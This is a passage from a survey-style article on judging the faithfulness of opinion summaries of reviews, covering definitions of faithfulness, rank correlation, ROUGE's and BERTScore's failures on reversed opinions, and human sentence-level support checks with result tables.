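# Evaluating Abstractive Summaries of Opinions: Automatic Metrics and Human Judgement of Faithfulness

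## What an opinion summary is and what makes one faithful

An opinion summary is a short text that reports what many people said about one product, place or question. The opinions usually come from a shop or a review site. For example, a hotel collects several hundred reviews, which few travellers will read in full, and a program condenses them into a paragraph. Programs can also summarise citizens' comments on public policy. Most readers will never check the summary against the original comments, so developers need a way to find out whether it is faithful. They can ask human judges, which is slow and expensive, or compute a score. The most popular score, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one, and several research groups now distrust it.

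Researchers have to define faithfulness before they can measure it. They have settled on several definitions, sometimes using the same name for different ones.

### Opinions, aspects and polarity

Liu (2015), in *Aspect Sentiment Classification*, defines an opinion by five parts: an entity such as a hotel, an aspect of the entity such as its rooms, the sentiment towards that aspect, the person who holds it, and the time at which they expressed it. For summaries, the aspect and the polarity of the sentiment (positive or negative) matter most. Amplayo, Bražinskas and colleagues (2022), in the tutorial *Beyond Opinion Mining*, describe the opinions in a set of reviews as a list of aspect-polarity pairs. Dropping the other three parts is reasonable when every review concerns the same hotel, but it means that a complaint from before a renovation counts as much as one from after it.

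A review needs to be split into aspects because, as Liu points out, someone who writes a positive review may not like everything. For example, a guest who slept badly may still give four stars.

The pair still loses detail. "The rooms were clean" and "the rooms were huge" both become (rooms, positive), unless cleanliness and size count as separate aspects. In *FactSim*, Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026) avoid this problem by recording a feature together with its quality, so "the shoes are comfortable" becomes (shoes, comfortable).

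### Why reviews are harder than news

A news article is a single source and presumably consistent, so a summary of it is accurate if the names, dates and events match. Reviewers, however, contradict one another. In *OpinSummEval*, Shen and Wan (2023) quote one customer of a car wash who says that nobody can beat the price and another who calls it badly overpriced for anyone who does not drive in mud. Neither has made a mistake that a summariser could correct. Anghinoni and Sanchez conclude that an opinion summary has to cover the claims reviewers make most often, whether or not those claims are true.

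The right summary depends on the mix of reviews. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) uses the example of *Rotten Tomatoes*, a website that prints a short consensus text above the verdicts of many film critics. The sentiment of the consensus text should match the critics' overall sentiment, so removing most of the negative reviews should make the summary more positive.

### Two kinds of system and two test sets

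An extractive system copies sentences from the reviews into its summary. An abstractive system writes new wording, so it can merge what five people said into one sentence, but it can also include claims that no reviewer made.

*MeanSum* (Chu and Liu, 2018) includes an example in which an extractive and an abstractive summary both go wrong. Eight customers gave a Las Vegas nail salon four stars on average, and most of them loved it. The extractive system returned one customer's complaint that a rude employee had turned her away. Every word came from a real review, but the summary misrepresents the salon. The abstractive system conveyed the general enthusiasm, but it added a visit on a Saturday afternoon and a great selection of colours, neither of which appears in the reviews.

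Researchers often score such output by comparing it with a reference summary, which a person writes from the same reviews. Metrics are called reference-based if they need a reference summary and reference-free if they don't. Much of the evidence on review summaries comes from two collections of reference summaries.

Chu and Liu made the first from Yelp reviews of businesses. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to write 200 summaries, each covering eight reviews, and set aside 100 for testing. The second comes from *Unsupervised Opinion Summarization as Copycat-Review Generation* (Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov, 2019) and uses Amazon product reviews in four categories: electronics, clothing, home and kitchen, and personal care. It has 60 products, 28 for development and 32 for testing, each with eight reviews and three reference summaries.

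Chu and Liu asked the Yelp writers for summaries that read like reviews themselves, preferring "This place is expensive" to "Users thought this place was expensive". A writer who follows this rule has no natural way to show whether seven customers found the place expensive or two did. The summaries that researchers compare machine summaries against therefore leave out most of the information about how many customers shared each view.

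The references are also incomplete. Anghinoni and Sanchez counted the claims in eight Amazon reviews of a pair of children's dance tights. "Perfect" came up six times, "durable" and "good fit" five times each, and "convertible" three times. None of the three human summaries includes every claim that reviewers made more than once, yet all three advise buying a larger size, although "runs small" came up only twice. The advice is useful to a buyer, and a sensible person might well include it. But a metric based on similarity to these references will measure agreement with the writers' sense of what is useful as well as fidelity to the reviews.

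Eight reviews is also unrealistically few. Hosking, Tang and Lapata (2024), in *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization*, remark that a shopper could just read eight reviews, whereas popular products may have thousands. With larger collections, the reference summary may itself be unreliable. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, questions whether a person can remember so many reviews, let alone weigh each opinion correctly.

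### Four things that "faithful" can mean

Suppose a hotel has eight reviews. Six call the rooms clean, one calls them dirty, and one doesn't mention cleanliness. Three of the eight complain about noise at night, and one mentions free parking. A "faithful" summary of these reviews could mean any of four things.

Support is the weakest requirement, met when at least one review backs the statement. Polarity requires the summary's verdict on each aspect to match the prevailing verdict among the guests who mentioned it. Weight requires a statement to be as prominent in the summary as it is in the reviews, so that a single remark is not presented as the general view. Coverage requires the summary to include everything major.

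Here is how four candidate summaries fare.

| Candidate summary | Support | Polarity | Weight | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The rooms were clean. It was noisy at night." | Yes | Right | Roughly right | Yes |
| "The rooms were dirty." | Yes, from one guest | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| "Parking is free." | Yes, from one guest | Right | Wrong | No |
| "The pool is lovely." | No | Nothing to compare | Wrong | No |

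The sentence about the pool is invented, so it is unfaithful under any sensible definition. "The rooms were dirty" is harder to catch. One guest did say so, and a checker who stops at the first supporting review will accept it, even though six of the seven guests who mentioned cleanliness said the opposite.

The summary "Parking is free" contradicts no guest, but it consists entirely of one guest's remark. That is a fault only if the summary is meant to represent the guests. Hosking and colleagues also want a summary to help readers choose between hotels by including what sets each one apart, and free parking may do that better than clean rooms.

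The best candidate can also be criticized. It states the noise as flatly as the cleanliness, though only three of the eight guests reported noise and six reported clean rooms. Whether this is a distortion depends on why the other five guests did not mention noise. If they slept well, "It was noisy at night" overstates the case. If they simply did not think to write about it, then everyone who had something to say about noise agreed. We cannot tell from the reviews which is true. "Most guests found the rooms clean, and some complained of noise at night" would avoid the problem, but Chu and Liu's instructions discouraged sentences of this kind.

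### What researchers choose to measure

Amplayo and colleagues take the weak view. Their criterion, input faithfulness, requires the reviews to cover the summary's content, so the summary must not introduce anything new or confuse one entity with another. "The rooms were dirty" is faithful by this definition. Bražinskas and colleagues likewise asked workers whether the reviews supported each sentence fully, partly or not at all, but they had a separate criterion, opinion consensus, for whether a summary reflects the common opinions.

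Malon notes that earlier researchers who checked summaries by hand counted a summary as fully faithful if even one review supported it. He argues instead that a summary should include a statement only if many reviews imply it, and he measures the share that do, which he calls prevalence. In the hotel example, "The rooms were clean" has a prevalence of six in eight, while "The rooms were dirty" and "Parking is free" have one in eight each. Prevalence shows that both minority statements have little support, but it does not show that other guests contradict the first and nobody disputes the second.

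Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, come closest to separating all four demands. Their raters give separate scores for faithfulness, sentiment consistency, relevance and aspect coverage, which correspond fairly well to support, polarity, weight and coverage. The criteria still overlap slightly, because raters must also lower the faithfulness score if a summary overgeneralises. A summary that says "The rooms were dirty" when only one guest said so arguably overgeneralises, so it can be faithful by the tutorial's definition and unfaithful by this one.

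A similar separation appears in the scoring prompt of *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026). A judge lists any opinions that the reviews do not support, and gives separate marks from zero to ten for questions such as how completely the summary includes the important opinions and whether it preserves positive, negative and mixed opinions without reversing or diluting them. Anghinoni and Sanchez instead compute two scores and merge them. Their consistency score compares each claim in the summary with its closest match in the reviews, so one match is enough. Their coverage score compares each claim in the reviews with the summary, so a claim that many reviewers make counts many times.

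*OpinioRAG* (2025) uses the name "opinion faithfulness" for two measures. In the first, a language model checks whether an expert's summary supports the claims in the generated summary, without using the reviews. "Parking is free" would fail if the expert didn't mention parking, even if a guest said it in a review. The second measure compares an opinion in the summary with opinions retrieved from the reviews. Readers need to know which measure a score comes from to interpret it.

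Weight can be understood in more than one way. *Less Is More?* (2025) instructs a judge to pick the summary whose ratio of positive to negative opinions is closest to the ratio in the reviews. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) instructs the judge to work out what share of the distinct positive opinions and what share of the distinct negative opinions each summary mentions, then prefer the summary whose two shares are closer to equal. If both judges count distinct opinions, the two criteria coincide, since a summary that mentions half of the positive opinions and half of the negative ones preserves the original ratio.

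In the hotel example, the positive opinions are that the rooms were clean and that parking is free, and the negative ones are that the rooms were dirty and that the nights were noisy. The summaries "The rooms were clean. It was noisy at night." and "Parking is free. The rooms were dirty." each mention one positive and one negative opinion. They are therefore equally balanced if we count distinct opinions, even though the second rests on two isolated remarks. Balance between praise and complaint is worth having, but we also need to know how many guests support each statement.

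### Rank correlation and its two levels

Researchers who propose a metric usually defend it by showing that it ranks summaries much as people do. They often report a rank correlation, which ranges from -1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. A value near 0 means that knowing one ranking is little help in guessing the other.

The two common versions are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. Kendall's tau is the share of summary pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose a person ranks the clean-and-noisy hotel summary first, then parking, then dirty, then the pool, and a metric swaps the middle two. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the number of places each summary moves between the two rankings. It squares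 these distances, so a large move lowers rho far more than a small one. For this same swap, rho is 0.80.

The gap between 0.67 and 0.80 shows the risk of comparing results across studies. Shen and Wan report tau, while Siledar and colleagues report rho, and the same value means different things for each. Tau is easier to interpret. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.2 means that the metric orders 60% of pairs as people do, compared with 50% by chance.

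The other choice is whether to rank systems or individual summaries. Shen and Wan had 14 systems summarise the reviews of 100 businesses, which makes 1,400 summaries. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) sets out the calculation. At the system level, one averages each system's metric scores and its human scores separately, then computes a single correlation between the two resulting orderings of the 14 systems. At the summary level, one computes a correlation for each business across its 14 summaries, then averages the 100 correlations.

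System-level and summary-level correlations can disagree sharply. For example, people might prefer system A's summary to system B's for each of three hotels, while a metric gives A 9 points and B 1 for the first hotel, then A 4 and B 5 for each of the others. A has the higher average score, so the system-level correlation is 1. But the metric ranks the summaries correctly for only one of the three hotels, so the summary-level correlation is -0.33. This metric could be adequate for a company deciding which system to install, but it would be a poor guide for choosing between two summaries of the same hotel.

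## How ROUGE scores a summary and why it misses reversed opinions

Lin (2004) designed ROUGE for summaries of any kind. It counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and "dirty" counts as much as "the". This makes it a risky guide to opinions, because "The rooms were clean" and "The rooms were dirty" share three of their four words.

### How the score works

The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and the package that *ROUGE* describes contains several measures. The main one, ROUGE-N, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The first step is to count the matches:

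matches = Σ min(times the n-gram occurs in the summary, times it occurs in the reference)

The sum runs over all the different n-grams in the reference. Because of the minimum, a summary that repeats a word gains nothing unless the reference repeats it too. The matches then give three scores:

- recall = matches ÷ number of n-grams in the reference
- precision = matches ÷ number of n-grams in the summary
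- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a longer summary has more chances to match. *ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) gives an example in which the reference is "The phone is very lightweight. The display is also very bright and clear." A terse summary of eight words gets a recall of 0.46 and a precision of 0.75. A rambling one, which mentions that the phone was a gift to the writer's girlfriend, gets a higher recall of 0.69 but a precision of only 0.20. The terse summary has an F1 of 0.57, and the rambling one 0.31. Ganesan points out that both summaries contain the main points of the reference, so a low F1 may only mean that a summary is wordy.

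ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between, and uses its length as the number of matches. ROUGE-SU4 counts single words as well as pairs of words that appear in the same order and close to each other.

Researchers can also process both texts before counting. Stemming cuts off word endings, so "rooms" matches "room". Stop-word removal deletes very common words such as "the" and "were".

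### Clean rooms and dirty rooms

These settings can change which of two summaries scores higher. *Red-faced ROUGE* (Tay, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) compares two candidates, "Clean room" and "The rooms were dirty", with the reference "The rooms were neat and clean".

Without any processing, "Clean room" has one match, because "room" and "rooms" count as different words. Its recall is 1/6 and its precision is 1/2, for an F1 of 0.25. "The rooms were dirty" matches on "the", "rooms" and "were". Its recall is 3/6 and its precision is 3/4, for an F1 of 0.60. The summary that reverses the opinion therefore scores more than twice as high as the one that gets it right. On ROUGE-2, "The rooms were dirty" shares two word pairs with the reference and scores 0.50, while "Clean room" shares none and scores 0.

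| Processing | ROUGE-1, "Clean room" | ROUGE-1, "The rooms were dirty" | ROUGE-L, "Clean room" | ROUGE-L, "The rooms were dirty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Stemming | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Stop-word removal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Stemming alone gives "Clean room" a second match, but the wrong summary still scores slightly higher. Stop-word removal alone produces a tie, because it removes "the" and "were", two of the three words that the wrong summary had matched. "Clean room" scores higher on ROUGE-1 only when both steps are applied. Even then, ROUGE-L gives a tie, because "clean" comes before "room" in the candidate and after it in the reference.

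The result in the last row is correct only because the reference lacks the word "dirty". "The rooms were spacious" would also score 0.40. Stop-word lists also often include "not". With such a list, "The rooms were not clean" is reduced to "room clean" and scores 0.80, the same as "Clean room".

### Three tests on summaries that people wrote

To measure how often this happens, Tay and colleagues ran three experiments on Opinosis, a collection of 51 sets of review sentences. Each set concerns one aspect of a hotel, car or gadget, such as a car's mileage, and comes with several human-written summaries. After deleting duplicates, they had 223 summaries averaging about 17 words.

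The first experiment tested whether ROUGE can pick out a summary of the right aspect. Each of the 223 summaries served once as the reference. The researchers compared it with two others chosen at random, one about the same aspect and one about a different aspect. They masked the words that name the aspect, so ROUGE could not succeed just by matching "rooms" with "rooms".

ROUGE-1 did fairly well, with a higher F1 for the summary of the same aspect in 76% of the triplets (77% with stemming). With recall instead of F1, the figure was 66% (68% with stemming). ROUGE-2 succeeded in only about a third of the triplets, mainly because many of these short texts share no word pair with the reference. Both candidates then score zero, and a tie counts as a failure.

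The masking makes this test harder than ordinary use, where a summary about rooms usually contains the word "rooms". ROUGE probably detects topic better in practice than it did here. Still, for a reference about a car's performance, it gave a summary about hotel prices a score of 0.125 and another summary of the car's performance only 0.069. Each shared only the word "good" with the reference, and the one about hotel prices scored higher because it was shorter.

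The second experiment tested polarity. Two people labelled every summary as positive or negative, and a third settled disagreements. For 38 of the 51 aspects, all the summaries had the same polarity. The researchers took pairs of summaries on these aspects, kept one as the reference, and made two versions of the other. A program replaced sentiment words with synonyms from Wiktionary in one version and with antonyms in the other. This produced 104 triplets, each made up of a reference and the two altered versions, with about 12% of the words changed on average.

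ROUGE gave the two versions identical scores in at least 90% of the triplets, whichever variant and processing the researchers used. For example, a version calling the rooms "clean, big and comforting" and one calling them "clean, small and comfortless" both had a ROUGE-1 of 0.222 against the reference "The rooms were very neat and clean". Neither "big" nor "small" matches a word in the reference.

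The researchers expected this result from the formula, and the experiment is somewhat biased against ROUGE. ROUGE can reward the right opinion only through an exact match, and the experiment rules that out by replacing the original word in both versions. In practice, such matches can help, since people who like their rooms do tend to write "clean". The substitutions are also crude. The "poor" in "poor engine performance" became "impoverished" in one version and "rich" in the other, and "clean" remained in both descriptions of the rooms.

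The third experiment avoids these problems because it uses summaries exactly as people wrote them. The remaining 13 aspects had both positive and negative summaries. The researchers formed 142 triplets, each with a reference, a summary of the same polarity and one of the opposite polarity, all about the same aspect. They left out ROUGE-2 because most of its scores were zero. The other variants scored the same-polarity summary higher in 39% to 50% of cases.

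The table gives the ROUGE-1 results of all three experiments, with F1 for the first.

| Processing | Right aspect scored higher (223 triplets) | Synonym and antonym versions tied (104) | Right polarity scored higher (142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 95% | 48% |
| Stemming | 77% | 93% | 48% |
| Stop-word removal | 65% | 95% | 43% |
| Both | 68% | 91% | 45% |

I would not conclude from the last column that ROUGE favours the wrong opinion. Ties count against ROUGE, the same summaries recur in many triplets, and random guessing on 142 triplets could easily score anywhere between 42% and 58%. Still, a useful metric should do better than random guessing.

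One triplet concerned the buttons of a Kindle e-reader. The reference praises them and welcomes an end to "accidental button presses". A summary complaining that "the buttons are not easily pressed" scored 0.118, while one that called the five-way button magical scored 0. The complaint scored higher because "presses" and "pressed" have the same stem.

Tay and colleagues recommend that researchers report their ROUGE settings along with the score, and separately check whether the summary and the reference discuss the same aspect and whether their sentiments agree. F1 worked better than recall, stemming often helped, and stop-word removal usually hurt. The combination that fixed the "Clean room" example did worse than stemming alone in both the aspect test and the opposite-polarity test, which is a good reason not to choose settings based on a single example.

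Few researchers seem to have followed the first recommendation. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that use ROUGE and found that authors routinely omit the settings, so most of the scores cannot be reproduced. Thousands of papers used nonstandard programs whose bugs produce wrong scores. Even the original program may not follow the published formula. When Ganesan rewrote it in Java, the original appeared to add 1 to every count for ROUGE-2 and above.

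### A glowing summary of a disappointing restaurant

Reversed opinions also get good scores in summaries from real systems. Shen and Wan show a restaurant summary by T5, a general-purpose Google language model that they had trained further for this task. The reference summary describes a family business that started out excellent and has been going downhill. It says that the gyro meat "doesn't seem fresh" and advises against the gyros, but describes the other food as pretty good and the service as ok.

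T5's summary opens with "I love pita cafe" and ends with a promise to return. In between, it calls the food delicious, the service great and the gyro meat fresh, if a bit dry. Its ROUGE-1 score is 34.5 out of 100, compared with T5's average of 27.1 on the Yelp test set. The summary also scores above average on ROUGE-2 (8.8 against 4.2) and ROUGE-L (19.0 against 17.8).

The summary gets its points for sharing "the gyro meat", "fresh", "food", "good" and "service" with the reference. The reference's complaint about freshness depends on the word "doesn't", but leaving out one word lowers a ROUGE score very little. Shen and Wan chose this example to make a point, so we can't infer from it how often T5 makes this error. It does show that a summary can score above average and still get the main message wrong. Across all 14 systems in their study, ROUGE scores correlated poorly with human ratings.

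### The reference as a standard

Even if ROUGE detected every reversed opinion, it would still measure how closely a summary resembles what one person, or a few people, happened to write.

The Yelp test set has only one reference for each business, and people disagree about what belongs in a summary. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to summarise 100 news articles, averaging about 17 sentences, and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. Five people together marked 5.4 sentences per article, but at least three of them agreed on only 0.6. When they were given three questions for the summary to answer, at least three agreed on 1.4. Reviews lack the news convention of putting the most important facts first, so I see no reason to expect more agreement about them.

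Kryściński and colleagues also collected up to ten references for each news article, and were surprised to find that ROUGE scores then tended to follow human ratings slightly less closely than with one reference. In principle, more references should help, because researchers can score a summary against each one and keep the best result, which gives the summary credit for matching any of them.

Shen and Wan note that a system that writes summaries longer than any of the references is unlikely to score well, even if the extra detail would help a customer decide.

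Many of the references are in the first person because the Yelp writers had to sound like reviewers, and this causes a problem specific to reviews. If the reference is "I loved this hotel and the rooms were clean", the summary "Most guests found the rooms clean" shares three words with it and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.40. "I loved this hotel but the rooms were dirty" shares seven and gets 0.78. A system can therefore raise its score by imitating an enthusiastic customer, and reporting how many guests held a view lowers it.

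One of the Amazon references for the children's dance tights begins by saying that the writer bought them for a three-year-old daughter. A summary that repeats this detail in the first person gets higher recall than one that leaves it out. Anghinoni and Sanchez, who reproduce this reference, add that the wording of such references favours extractive systems over abstractive ones. Extractive systems copy sentences from the reviews, so their summaries already sound like a reviewer.

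ROUGE's most serious weakness for measuring faithfulness is that it never uses the reviews. If the reference in the hotel example is "The rooms were clean. It was noisy at night.", then "Parking is free" scores 0, although a guest did report it. The invented "The pool is lovely" scores 0.15 because it shares the word "the" with the reference. A summary that repeats a mistake in the reference also gets credit for it.

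Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 machine summaries against their news articles by hand and found factual inconsistencies in 60 of them. In one article, a teacher tackled a student who had opened fire at a school, but the summary said that the teacher had opened fire. ROUGE and the usual human ratings of relevance and fluency still don't explicitly test for such errors, though news summaries from 2019 are a poor guide to how often today's systems make them.

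### BERTScore, a softer way to match

The obvious way to fix exact matching is to give credit for words with similar meanings, which Ganesan's ROUGE 2.0 does with a dictionary of synonyms. Once "screen" matches "display", the terse phone summary's score rises from 0.57 to 0.67. Other researchers had similar ideas, but Kryściński and colleagues report that none of these variants was widely adopted.

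*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) was more successful. It replaced the dictionary with BERT, a language model that turns each word of a text into a vector, or list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "cool" gets one vector in a sentence about the weather and another in a sentence about a band. BERTScore measures how similar two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

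The rest resembles ROUGE-1. For each word in the reference, the program finds the most similar word in the summary and records the cosine. Recall is the average of these values. Precision is the same average, with each summary word matched to the closest word in the reference. F1 combines the two as before. Researchers can also give rare words more weight.

The raw scores fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret, so Zhang and colleagues rescale them. They computed the average score b for a million random pairs of sentences and replaced each score x with (x − b)/(1 − b), so that unrelated sentences score near 0. The rescaling does not change how the metric ranks summaries.

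BERTScore's advantage over ROUGE is clearest with paraphrases. For the reference "people like foreign cars", Zhang and colleagues compare "consumers prefer imported cars" with "people like visiting places abroad". ROUGE-1 is 0.25 for the faithful paraphrase and 0.44 for the sentence about travel, because the travel sentence repeats "people like". BERTScore can match "consumers" with "people" and "imported" with "foreign". In tests on 363 machine translation and image captioning systems, it agreed with human judgements better than earlier metrics did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, also recommends it over ROUGE for texts that express the same meaning in different words.

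Translation and captioning are lenient tests for this purpose, though, because a competent translator seldom writes the opposite of the original, while a summariser can easily pick the wrong side when reviews conflict. Anghinoni and Sanchez tried both metrics on short sentences, using "The car is fast" as the reference.

| Sentence | Compared with the reference | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
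| "The car is quick" | Same claim | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| "The car is not slow" | Same claim | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| "The car is slow" | Opposite claim | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| "The car is not fast" | Opposite claim | 0.89 | 0.90 |

BERTScore gives "slow" a slightly higher score than "quick" as a match for "fast", probably because "fast" and "slow" appear in similar sentences. BERT learned its vectors by predicting missing words, and either word fits the gap in "The car is very ...".

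A larger study supports the conclusion drawn from these few invented sentences, which prove little on their own. In *Measuring Similarity of Opinion-bearing Sentences*, Tay, Zhang and colleagues (2021) collected 1,635 pairs of review sentences about laptops and restaurants. The sentences in each pair had at least one aspect in common. Mechanical Turk workers rated each pair from 0 (completely different opinions) to 4 (the same opinion).

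ROUGE-1 barely correlated with these ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.04 for laptops and 0.07 for restaurants. MoverScore, which compares BERT's word vectors much as BERTScore does, reached 0.17 and 0.16. The study did not include BERTScore itself. The best existing metric was Sentence-BERT, which turns each sentence into one vector, with 0.31 and 0.33.

Sentence-BERT did much worse where opinions conflicted. Its tau was 0.27 for laptops and 0.28 for restaurants among pairs that people had rated as broadly similar, but 0.11 and 0.07 among pairs they had rated as broadly different. In one pair, a diner complained that "tuna wasn't so fresh either" and another had eaten "the best tuna I have ever had". Sentence-BERT placed this pair in the most similar quarter of the collection, although people had placed it in the least similar.

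The fault comes from what these models learned, and further training can reduce it. *Measuring Similarity of Opinion-bearing Sentences* trained Sentence-BERT on Yelp reviews, using star ratings to teach it that a positive and a negative review of the same business are different. Tau rose to 0.43 for laptops and 0.57 for restaurants. Conflicting opinions remained harder than similar ones, especially when a reviewer only implied an opinion, such as by reporting a wait of more than half an hour for drinks.

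BERTScore still compares the summary with the same human reference as ROUGE does, and in this form it never uses the reviews. It can also underrate good summaries that depart from the reference. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.41 for news summaries by the language model GPT-4o, measured against 11 human references. The researchers judged the summaries good enough for their purposes, partly because BERTScore tends to underestimate highly abstractive writing. They may well be right. But if a good summary can score low and one that reverses an opinion can score high, evaluators need a lot of other evidence besides the score.

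### Why researchers still use ROUGE

ROUGE is quick and inexpensive to run, and with fixed settings it gives the same result every time. A developer can run it after every change to a system, which would be impractical with human judges. It also gives a rough indication of topic, as the first experiment on the Opinosis summaries showed. A sudden, large drop in a system's score is a good reason to look for a bug.

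Ganesan also defends ROUGE as a way to compare systems. A score of 0.30 means little on its own, but this matters much less when several systems perform the same task and we only want to know which does best, because all of them are scored against the same references and are subject to the same penalty for using synonyms.

I think this is partly right. Averaging over a hundred businesses should remove much of the luck in individual word matches, but it can't remove a system's consistent biases. A system that praises every restaurant will praise the bad ones too, and T5's summary shows how little that may lower its score. A system that paraphrases heavily will lose points on every summary, however faithful it is. Reiter (2022), in *why is rouge so popular*, has a more basic doubt, because he knows of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts whether a summary is useful in the real world. In a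 student project he describes, it predicted usefulness poorly.

ROUGE is probably popular largely out of habit and because it lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones. Shen and Wan surveyed 21 papers on opinion summaries from 2018 to 2023. Most reported ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and the list in Shen and Wan's appendix names only four that added another kind of metric.

More recent papers rely less on ROUGE. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* uses BERTScore and another neural metric to compare summaries with references, and a language model that reads the reviews to assess polarity and support. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) dropped ROUGE in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, which builds on a 2025 conference paper that reported it alongside several other automatic scores and human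 assessment.

Their replacement has some of the same weaknesses. To test whether a summary of 20 well-chosen reviews is as good as a summary of all of them, they use the summary of all the reviews as the reference and compare the two by the cosine of their vectors. They treat values above 0.8 as a sign that the summaries mean the same thing and differ mainly in style. This avoids the quirks of human writers, but any mistake in that reference becomes part of the standard. Given the two opinions about the tuna, I would also want to see some reversed summaries score below 0.8 before trusting that threshold.

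## Checking each summary sentence against the reviews by hand

A summary can wrongly call a burger joint a veggie restaurant and lose very little on ROUGE. Bražinskas and colleagues give this example to explain why they also paid people to compare summaries from their system, Copycat, with the reviews. They called this three-way check "content support". Several other teams used it in 2020 and 2021, some calling it "veridicality".

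### What the annotator does

The researchers first split each summary into sentences. An annotator reads the reviews, takes the sentences one at a time, and chooses one of three answers:

- Full support: the reviews reflect all of the sentence's content.
- Partial support: the reviews reflect only some of it.
- No support: the reviews do not reflect it.

*OPINION DIGEST* (Suhara, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the screen its annotators saw, with eight reviews of a Mediterranean restaurant and a six-sentence summary. One sentence praises the "great selection of sauces and cheeses". The reviewers mention several sauces but no cheese, so the sensible answer is partial support. The sentence "The chicken is so tender and juicy" is harder to judge. One customer ordered chicken shawarma and found the meal delicious, but nobody describes the chicken as tender or juicy, so an annotator could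 defend either partial support or no support.

Three people judged each sentence in both studies. Bražinskas and colleagues hired only Mechanical Turk workers in the US, the UK and Canada who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with a 98% approval rate. Workers also needed a perfect score on a qualification test, which asked whether they were native English speakers and included a miniature version of the task. The same workers then chose the best and worst of several whole summaries, and the researchers told them to reread the reviews before each part. Suhara and colleagues used expert workers from the crowdsourcing company FigureEight.

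An annotator needs only one matching passage to mark a summary sentence as fully supported, but has to read every review to be sure that it has no support. Annotators who skim will therefore sometimes mark a sentence as unsupported when a review does support it.

### From votes to percentages

Suhara and colleagues pooled all the answers and reported the share in each category. Suppose three annotators judge a two-sentence hotel summary, answering "full, full, partial" for the first sentence and "partial, none, none" for the second. Each category then gets a third of the answers. A majority vote would instead label the first sentence as fully supported and the second as unsupported, and partial support would disappear from the results.

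A pooled figure of 23% for no support could therefore come from 23% of sentences that all three annotators rejected or from 69% that only one of them rejected, so it doesn't show that 23% of the sentences are invented.

The percentages also apply to single sentences, but a customer reads the whole summary. If each sentence independently had an 80% chance of being fully supported, only about a third of five-sentence summaries would be fully supported. Errors probably cluster in bad summaries, so the true share would be higher, but still well below 80%.

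Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, give a good reason to have annotators judge each sentence rather than give one verdict on the whole summary. In principle, one unfaithful sentence should make the whole summary unfaithful, so the verdict should follow the lowest sentence score. The researchers tested this on four collections, mostly of news summaries, in which people had given each summary a single verdict. They had five language models judge every sentence, then compared how well the lowest score and the average fitted the human verdicts. The average fitted better for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

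A human annotator rechecked 78 of the sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed, and found 61 of them unfaithful. People evidently pass a summary when most of it is right, which is harder to do when they check each sentence.

### Results for systems from 2018 to 2021

The published figures are mainly of historical interest because they come from systems older than today's large language models. MeanSum and Copycat learned from reviews alone. Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning for Opinion Summarization*, trained FewSum on reviews and a small number of human-written summaries. Suhara and colleagues' OpinionDigest extracts short opinion phrases, groups similar ones, and writes a summary from the largest groups. DenoiseSum learned to recover a review from distorted versions of it. Amplayo, Angelidis and Lapata (2021), in *Aspect-Controllable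 Opinion Summarization*, built AceSum, which can write about whichever aspects a user chooses.

| Evaluation | Reviews | Summaries by | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat | Yelp | Copycat | 44.5% | 32.5% | 23.0% |
| | | MeanSum | 28.4% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| Copycat | Amazon | Copycat | 38.2% | 34.0% | 27.8% |
| | | MeanSum | 24.4% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| FewSum | Amazon | FewSum | 43.1% | 34.1% | 22.8% |
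| | | Copycat | 46.2% | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| OpinionDigest | Yelp | OpinionDigest | 29.8% | 47.9% | 22.3% |
| | | MeanSum | 23.3% | 42.6% | 34.2% |
| DenoiseSum | Yelp | DenoiseSum | 55.1% | 24.3% | 20.5% |
| | | MeanSum | 41.7% | 20.4% | 38.0% |
| | | People | 63.6% | 23.6% | 12.8% |
| AceSum, general summaries | Products | AceSum | 59.9% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| | | People (copied sentences) | 88.4% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
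| AceSum, one aspect | Products | AceSum | 54.2% | 32.3% | 13.5% |
| | | People | 67.8% | 20.7% | 11.6% |

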